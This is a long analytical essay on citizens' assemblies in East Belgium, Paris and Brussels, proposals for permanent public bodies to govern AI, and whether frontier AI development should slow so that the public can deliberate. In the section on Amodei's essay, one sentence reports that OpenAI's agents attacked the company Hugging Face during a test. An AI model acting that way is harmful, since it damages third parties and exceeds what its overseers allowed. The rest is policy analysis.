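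East Belgium's record is clearest for its first assembly, on care, where seven of the 14 recommendations had an effect. One led to scholarships for student nurses. *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* reports that politicians took up 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, some in modified form. Twenty of the 41 were on housing. It does not give the total number of recommendations, which is needed to calculate the share taken up. Mehr Demokratie's *45 ideas on the future of housing* adds that there is no official breakdown of which recommendations the authorities have carried out fully and which only in part.

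*The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the system's first five years, reports that early recommendations often asked for something that already existed or were too vague to become law. Assembly members now explain their reasons in more detail, so that legislators can act on the aim even if they can't use the wording. Niessen and Reuchamps worked on the review and also helped design the system, so the review is not fully independent, though it discusses the system's problems.

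Workload was one problem. The law originally provided for one to three assemblies a year. Following up several sets of recommendations at once proved too much for the staff and the Council, so Parliament reduced the number to about one a year. A similar body for AI would have to choose its questions carefully.

#### Paris

Paris created its Citizens' Assembly in October 2021. The first group served from November 2021 to March 2023 (Ville de Paris, 2024), and later groups have served for about a year. Members can put questions to the city council and submit formal requests or draft municipal laws. The second group chose to work on "garden streets", where plants and open soil replace much of the paving. The city executive also asked it to consider homelessness.

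The second group also shortened the wait for an official response. Members met three times with politicians and officials to draft a law on homelessness, and turned 43 ideas into 20 measures, which the city council adopted in July 2024. Chwalisz argues in *From Recommendations to Implementation* that joint drafting takes longer but saves much of the time officials would otherwise spend reviewing a finished report. As the founder of DemocracyNext, she has an interest in showing that assemblies work. Her argument is plausible, but joint drafting also lets officials influence the recommendations before members have settled them.

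The city council has adopted the assembly's proposals quickly, but carrying them out is harder. One measure called for at least 3,000 new places in shelters. A year later, Ville de Paris' *Livret de suivi des mesures citoyennes* (2025) listed several sites, including two about to open for around 130 people, but did not give the number of places created so far. Another measure called for a committee in every district to follow the cases of people living on the street, and the city set these up within months. Because the city publishes its progress on each measure, residents can at least compare what it adopted with what it has done.

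#### Brussels

The Brussels climate assembly chooses a new group of residents by lot for each cycle. The fourth cycle has about 65 members and concerns digital technology. *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026) lists the cycle's main subjects as the environmental impact of equipment and infrastructure, access to digital services, dependence on technology companies, and the use of data and AI. Members first met on 10 October 2026, and more sessions are planned for November and December. They should give the regional government their recommendations in February 2027.

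New model releases during those four months are unlikely to matter much, because 40 per cent of Brussels residents aged 16 to 74 struggle with digital services or risk doing so, whichever model is most capable. The breadth of the theme is a bigger problem, because an assembly that has to cover data centres, accessibility and AI in a few weekends may produce general advice, as some of the nanotechnology exercises did.

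### Proposals for AI

Frazier has proposed a permanent body specifically for AI, the People's AI Constitution Council. One hundred randomly selected Americans would serve on it for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three model constitutions from those submitted by developers, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A developer would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts.

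The chosen constitutions would last two years. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would monitor how models trained on them performed. If new capabilities made one inadequate, CAISI could recall the Council and suggest amendments.

Frazier's plan has some practical advantages. Choosing a constitution should take less time than writing one, and federal contracts would give developers a reason to comply. The briefing comes before the term begins, so a new group could prepare while the old one was still serving. But a developer could turn down federal work, or train one model for the government and sell another to everyone else. The Council was only an outline when Frazier published the plan in June 2026.

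There are also plans for a permanent global body. Campaigners launched a Global Citizens' Assembly in New York in September 2024, with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others, and an initial focus on climate. Patel and Wilson (2025), who are both closely involved in setting up the assembly, said in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that it would start deliberating on AI in early 2026. It is not clear whether it did.

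The Global Citizens' Assembly also supports the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make local and global deliberation part of international AI governance. In July 2026, the campaign published a white paper and recommended ways to include citizens in the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. In September it still had only an interim secretariat and was holding workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies, so it is at a much earlier stage than the bodies in Belgium and Paris.

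Landemore's plan for a global constitution would also end with assemblies, but she would first consult people through chatbots. The global proposals have the right scale for companies that sell the same model almost everywhere. But no global government exists to act on the recommendations, so the assemblies would depend on national governments and developers to do so.

### Meeting by calendar and by trigger

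A permanent body can meet on fixed dates or when a particular event occurs. Fixed dates suit subjects that change slowly or have a known deadline, such as a threshold about to expire or a contract due for renewal. Meeting after an event suits developments whose timing nobody can predict, such as a serious accident or a model reaching a dangerous capability.

A trigger has to be fairly rare. If every new leading model triggered a session, members would meet about seven times a year, often over a very small improvement. Someone independent also has to decide whether an event counts, since a developer or minister with that power could avoid an awkward session. Frazier would leave this decision to CAISI. The law could also let, say, a third of the members call a session themselves.

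The following schedule is for an invented national body with 60 members, who serve for 18 months. Twenty of them change every six months.

| Date | Reason | What happens | Days for each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Calendar | 20 new members learn the basics of AI | 2 (new members only) |
| February to April | Calendar | Members review how much risk of a biological attack is tolerable, before the present limit expires | 6 |
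| June | Deadline | Ministers reply in public | 1 |
| July | Calendar | 20 members leave and 20 join | 2 (new members only) |
| 9 August | Trigger | Testers find that an unreleased model has crossed a biological threshold; officials suspend its release and the secretariat recalls the members | 0 |
| 23 August to 20 September | Trigger | Members consider what safeguards the developer must show before release | 4 |
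| 4 October | Deadline | Ministers reply and officials revise the suspension | 0 |
| October and November | Calendar | Members consider AI tutors in schools | 5 |
| December | Calendar | Members check progress and choose next year's topics | 1 |

The government replies to the trigger session eight weeks after the testers' finding. A one-off panel would have needed another 11 weeks to recruit its members and introduce them to AI, which would have moved the reply to 20 December. The four-week session is also short because members settled the general question in the spring and only have to decide how their limit applies to one model.

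The schedule has little room for a second emergency. Two more triggers would leave the members no time to discuss AI tutors in schools, which may affect far more people. The body could hold at most two trigger sessions a year and leave officials to handle further cases under limits the members had already set.

A recent Paris case suggests that a new panel can also work quickly in a crisis. In May 2026, during a scandal over sexual abuse in the city's schools, Mayor Emmanuel Grégoire convened 80 parents, chosen by lot from more than 1,500 volunteers, to consider how to organise the school week. Boursorama's *Crise du périscolaire à Paris* (2026) reports that he gave them five weeks. Paris already had a permanent assembly, but parents knew the schools firsthand.

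The parents finished in June. According to Boursorama's *Périscolaire à Paris*, 77 per cent of their votes favoured a four-day week. The mayor told them he personally opposed it, but promised that the city executive would take a position before the council met in mid-July. These dates exclude any time the city spent finding volunteers. Even so, a new panel can work quickly if a politician wants an answer, and its members may understand the problem better than members of a permanent body would.

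### Objections to a permanent body

#### Members become insiders

Members who spend two years with officials and developers may stop thinking like the rest of the public. Velghe and colleagues describe how the Council's representatives in East Belgium now meet informally with ministers and attend committee meetings. This contact helps them check what happens to recommendations, but it may also make them reluctant to criticise people they see regularly.

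Members of a permanent body are unusual even before they serve, since most people decline to take part. When East Belgium invited 1,000 residents to join the first Council, only 115 agreed, though Niessen and Reuchamps note that usually only about 5 per cent accept such invitations. People willing to serve for 18 months are probably more interested in politics than their neighbours.

Rotation limits the problem, and East Belgium also divides the work. Experienced members choose the topics and keep watch on the government, while newcomers write the recommendations. A body for AI could do the same, but recruiting people for each question would take up part of the time that permanence saves. Organisers could avoid some of the delay by keeping a list of people who have already agreed to serve.

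#### Their briefers capture them

In a permanent body, the same experts may have years to influence the members they teach. Under Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would compile the training material. CAISI would vet it, assess the proposed constitutions, and decide when to recall the Council. CAISI would therefore affect nearly everything the members knew about the constitutions, though it would not choose them.

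In Brussels, a group of experts from research, business, government and civil society suggests speakers and visits, and comments on members' early proposals. Hannaert, who writes for one of the institutes involved, says the group does not aim to steer the conclusions. That may well be true, but experts can still influence members by suggesting visits about some problems and not others.

East Belgium's Council appoints the moderators itself and sets up the committee that prepares the information. A permanent body can also learn whom to trust. If a developer's expert said in January that a certain failure was very unlikely, and it happened in June, members could remember this when the expert returned in the autumn. A jury that meets once can't check its witnesses' predictions this way. Organisers could keep a public record of witnesses' predictions for new members to read.

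#### Members tire

Only 31 of the first Paris group's 100 members attended its plenary session in March 2023, according to Ville de Paris' *Compte-rendu Séance plénière du 11 mars 2023* (2023). Members may have had many reasons to stay away, but the meeting came at the end of a 16-month term, and the city has since shortened terms.

In the invented schedule, a member who joined in January would serve 19 days in the first year. Mehr Demokratie's *Paris* reports that the third Paris group met for 15 half-days, less than half as much time. A trigger session also gives members only two weeks to arrange childcare or time off work. Those who can come at short notice may mostly be retired or have flexible jobs, so the sessions called for the most serious events could be the least representative.

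Paying members helps. In 2019, East Belgium paid them €64 per meeting, or €128 if it lasted more than four hours, and covered their travel. For trigger sessions, the organisers could also put a different third of the members on call every few months.

#### They lack authority

None of the three working bodies can overrule elected politicians. In Belgium, courts have held that members of parliament may treat popular opinion only as advice. East Belgium responds to this limit by making politicians reply in public, so that ignoring a recommendation is uncomfortable. But a body can meet for years without much power, as NICE's Citizens Council did.

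Limited local powers are a bigger obstacle for AI, because a region like Brussels can't tell developers how to train their models. A permanent body therefore needs the backing of a government or large customer that can make developers listen. Frazier would use federal contracts for this.

How long a permanent body lasts also depends on the law behind it. Velghe and colleagues say that East Belgium's legislation secures its system beyond the next election, but they are less confident about similar bodies in Brussels and Wallonia. A future parliament in East Belgium could still repeal the law.

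#### Lasting organisations matter more

Some political scientists argue that reformers put too much hope in assemblies of any kind. In their view, people mostly gain political power through organisations such as unions, parties, churches and campaign groups. Members of these groups share interests, learn to compromise, and can keep up pressure for years. A panel chosen by lot has no supporters to mobilise if a minister ignores it.

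ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres and childcare workers, is one example. Its organisers meet for four hours every other Monday. Its members disagreed sharply when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, but the coalition stayed together and helped win a large package of social legislation the next year. One hundred randomly chosen people seem unlikely to achieve this after a few weekends.

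The argument is convincing about power but less so about representation. Organised groups speak for their members, and many people affected by AI belong to no such group. An applicant rejected by a company's software probably doesn't know any of the others it rejected. A permanent body can include people like this, and its critics accept that a long-lasting assembly would build more loyalty than a brief one.

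A permanent body does not create organised groups just by inviting them to contribute. East Belgium originally required 100 signatures before the Council could consider a topic from the public, but so few proposals reached that number that Parliament removed the requirement.

A permanent citizens' body and interest groups could still work together. The groups could propose topics, give evidence, and hold the government to its reply. A teachers' union, for example, could check for years afterwards whether schools kept to the conditions a panel had set for AI tutors, because its members would be using the tutors every day.

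## Should development slow down so that the public can be consulted?

A slower pace would give the public more time to reach a view, but the pauses of 2026 were too short for most citizens' panels. Developers meant those pauses mainly for safety work. A legal waiting period of two or three months, which Anthropic's chief executive now proposes, would give a permanent citizens' body enough time. A newly recruited panel would need longer, and a slowdown of that length would probably require cooperation between rival companies and governments.

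### Why speed makes mistakes harder to correct

The political scientist Edward Woodhouse gives a theoretical reason to slow down. Like Collingridge, he follows Lindblom in recommending learning by trial and error. For that to work, problems need time to appear. Somebody has to collect the evidence and explain it to the people affected, who then need somewhere to negotiate with those in charge. Those in charge need a reason to negotiate, and the technology must not yet have so much momentum that change looks hopeless.

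Woodhouse points out that the more new things people try at once, the less attention each one gets. American chemical companies proposed several thousand new substances a year, so the few officials checking them could spend only weeks or months on each. Nuclear reactor suppliers sold 1,000-megawatt designs without waiting to see how smaller ones performed. Frontier AI testers have a similar problem when a new model takes the lead about every seven weeks.

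A slowdown reveals only the harms that appear in the extra time. Lung cancer took about 20 years to develop in asbestos workers, so delaying the use of asbestos by a year would have taught people little about that danger.

Woodhouse also objects to saying that "we" innovate too quickly, because a few companies, investors and military agencies set the pace for everyone else. He suggests that governments could slow innovation by cutting research subsidies. As a thought experiment, he imagines letting companies claim tax deductions for development costs only for technologies certified as social priorities. He admits this sounds outlandish, but points out that most people already accept long testing periods for new medicines.

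### What do current proposals say about the public?

An October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until, among other conditions, the public strongly supported going ahead. A stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The public could then end the ban only by persuading Congress to repeal the law.

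The letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, was more cautious. Willison (2026) reports that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the newsletter writer Zvi reads this as a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. Reece (2026) quotes a passage that includes "society at large" among those who may need to buy time, but the central request gives the public no part in deciding when to do so.

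In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for AI progress to slow immediately. He was worried that AI was speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace among democratic countries, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He also wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI and that a slower pace would leave more time for "the necessary public deliberations", but his three steps include no plan for holding them.

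Amodei rejects the calls for a pause that began in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He thinks current models can. This is essentially Collingridge's information problem. If people slow a technology before there is anything to learn from it, they accept the drawbacks of delay without becoming better informed. But Amodei is describing what researchers would learn, whereas the public would learn more from using released models and seeing how they affect work or schooling.

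His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law based on five principles, including limits on how quickly companies can use a new model to build the next. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and the essay gives no figures. Setting the thresholds means deciding how much risk to tolerate, so a citizens' panel could reasonably contribute.

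Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, want the public to have a more central role. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

### Are the pauses long enough?

The slowdowns companies have tried so far are much shorter than the ones Amodei wants. The last column uses the invented timetables for a permanent citizens' body and a one-off panel.

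| Slowdown | Length | What it delays | Could citizens deliberate in that time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause, announced in August 2026 | 2 weeks | One kind of training for its latest models | No |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 2 weeks | Using a new frontier model to improve the next | No |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least 6 weeks | The main training run of its next model | A permanent body could answer a narrow question, but without an official reply |
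| Amodei's proposed legal waiting period | 60 to 90 days | Using a much more capable model to develop its successors | A permanent body could, and might also receive a reply |
| The slowdown Amodei hopes for | 1 to 2 years | Critical levels of capability | A one-off panel could |

Axios reported OpenAI's two-week pause in August. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the details of Anthropic's two measures, which the company introduced voluntarily.

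A permanent body with a four-week deadline for the official reply would need 13 weeks to study a question, discuss it and receive the reply. That is 91 days, almost exactly the longest initial waiting period Amodei proposes. If its members already understood the question, the body could hold an emergency session and receive a reply in eight weeks. A new panel would need 20 weeks just to reach its recommendations.

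The waiting period would begin when a developer had a new model, possibly before the public could use it. Participants could still decide what evidence the developer should provide before it uses the model to build another.

Amodei also thinks democratic countries should not slow down by more than America's lead over China, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his second essay, reports that he puts that lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. If so, his limit would usually rule out the extra year or two he hopes for unless China slowed down too. A 40-week public process would fit within that limit only if the lead were longer than about nine months.

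### Would rivals slow down too?

Many people describe competition between AI developers as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do. One example is Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Landemore and Tang think the competition is closer to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal, but the stag then escapes. They would all rather have the stag, so a hunter leaves for a hare only after losing confidence that the others will stay.

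In their version, the stag is a shared slowdown that leaves time to make AI safe, and the hare is the lead a company or country gains by racing alone. The difference is easier to see with invented scores for a company with one rival, where a higher score is better for the company:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 3 |

If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down gives it an average score of 4p, while racing always gives it 3. It should therefore slow down if p is above 75 per cent. But if racing against a rival that slows down is worth 5 instead of 3, racing gives an average of 3 + 2p, which is always more than 4p. This change turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, in which the company will race even if it is certain its rival will slow down.

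The more rivals a company has, the less confident it can be that all of them will slow down. If four rivals are each 90 per cent likely to slow down, independently of one another, the chance that all four will do so is about 66 per cent. If each is 95 per cent likely, the chance is about 81 per cent. In this example, a small increase in trust is enough to change the company's decision.

Landemore and Tang want to create that trust with an assurance mechanism, a way for each side to see that the others are keeping to the agreement. They say it needs verification and a witness whom every side believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit independent evaluators, who could do much of the checking. But Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators engaged by the companies, using risk thresholds the companies have defined, cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

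They also describe two connected races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. American companies and officials argue against binding rules by saying that China would win if America slowed down. An agreement between the two governments would take away that argument, so the race between companies would be easier to slow as well.

Their argument works only if the participants really would prefer a shared slowdown. The heads of several companies have said that they would, but they risk little by saying so. Altman has also stressed that slowing down does not mean stopping, according to Eunews. A government that thinks leading in AI is worth almost any risk is in a prisoner's dilemma, and assurances that others will slow down won't persuade it to do the same.

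An assembly could help choose the thresholds, and it would not share a developer's interest in passing them. But ordinary members could not inspect a data centre, so they would depend on technical inspectors and on governments to let those inspectors in. The US government would also have to believe that Chinese members could speak freely, and the Chinese government would have to trust the American members.

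In her August essay, Landemore wrote that a global process of in-person deliberation, ending in an assembly, would be the right approach if people had a few years, but that they may not have that long. Governments or companies would therefore have to begin the first slowdown before a new assembly met.

### Will governments agree?

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much willingness to slow down. In September, President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated (Eunews) and said "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). White House adviser David Sacks told companies that they could slow down on their own. China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition", partly because Amodei also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

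The positions had changed little by the end of November. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, quotes Trump, speaking in China, as saying that the United States opposed "anything to control" the technology. The two governments had discussed a channel for talking about AI, but GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026) reports that Ian Bremmer thought neither was willing to slow down.

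The new American Congress may be more willing. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects the Democrats to have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even with every Democrat in favor, the bill could need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as stronger protection against the theft of model weights, and some of these could make a later slowdown easier.

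### What would a delay cost?

Amodei gives the strongest reason to hurry. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A delay could also postpone income gains, which would matter most to the poorest people.

Suppose a future model would lead to treatments that save 100,000 lives a year. If developers release it a year late and the treatments therefore arrive a year late, 100,000 people die who would otherwise have lived. But if the delay also lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, it saves more lives than it loses on average, as long as that chance falls by more than 0.1 percentage points.

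The figures are invented, and nobody can measure the second effect with any confidence. The actual harm from a slowdown may also be smaller, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, and treatments would still need trials however quickly AI discovered them. But much of that harm would fall on people who are already ill, so organisers of any consultation on a slowdown should include them.

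### Who can authorise a slowdown before the public has been heard?

A government that slows AI to consult the public has to act before it knows the result of the consultation. Opinion polls offer some support for slowing down. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63 per cent of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place. Wiblin reports that four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) points out that polls give only broad indications of how people may judge a proposal. Someone who favours a pause may not favour one that lasts two years or that China ignores.

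Developers have no public mandate to continue at their present pace either. Altman has said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin objects that nobody elected him to make that choice. Since the public has not given its considered agreement to either course, Collingridge would advise choosing the one that is easier to correct. A delay that expires after 90 days is usually easier to correct than the release of a powerful model's weights, though ending the delay cannot restore a lost lead or the life of someone who died waiting for treatment.

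Those who control a delay may also benefit from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, thinks Amodei pays too little attention to controlling the officials who would have the power to stop AI, and that leading companies could shape the rules to keep out competitors.

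A legislature could reduce both risks by fixing the first waiting period in law and requiring a public verdict before any extension. Deliberation would then be part of the delay. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* similarly suggests that deliberation may be an intentional way to slow things down just enough to reach legitimate decisions. The law would still need to specify what happens if the citizens' body fails to report on time. Otherwise, a developer could escape the limit by obstructing that body.

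Cambridge, Massachusetts, did something similar on a small scale in 1976. Biologists had already held their moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments, but residents had no comparable role until Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for such work. *When the Future Came to City Hall* (Observer, 2026) describes how the city convened a board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer. After months of hearings, the board recommended safeguards much like those the scientists had proposed, and the research went ahead. Observer credits the clear rules with attracting biotechnology companies to the city, although having Harvard and MIT nearby must have helped. Cambridge had only one laboratory to consider, and Harvard could not easily have moved it abroad.
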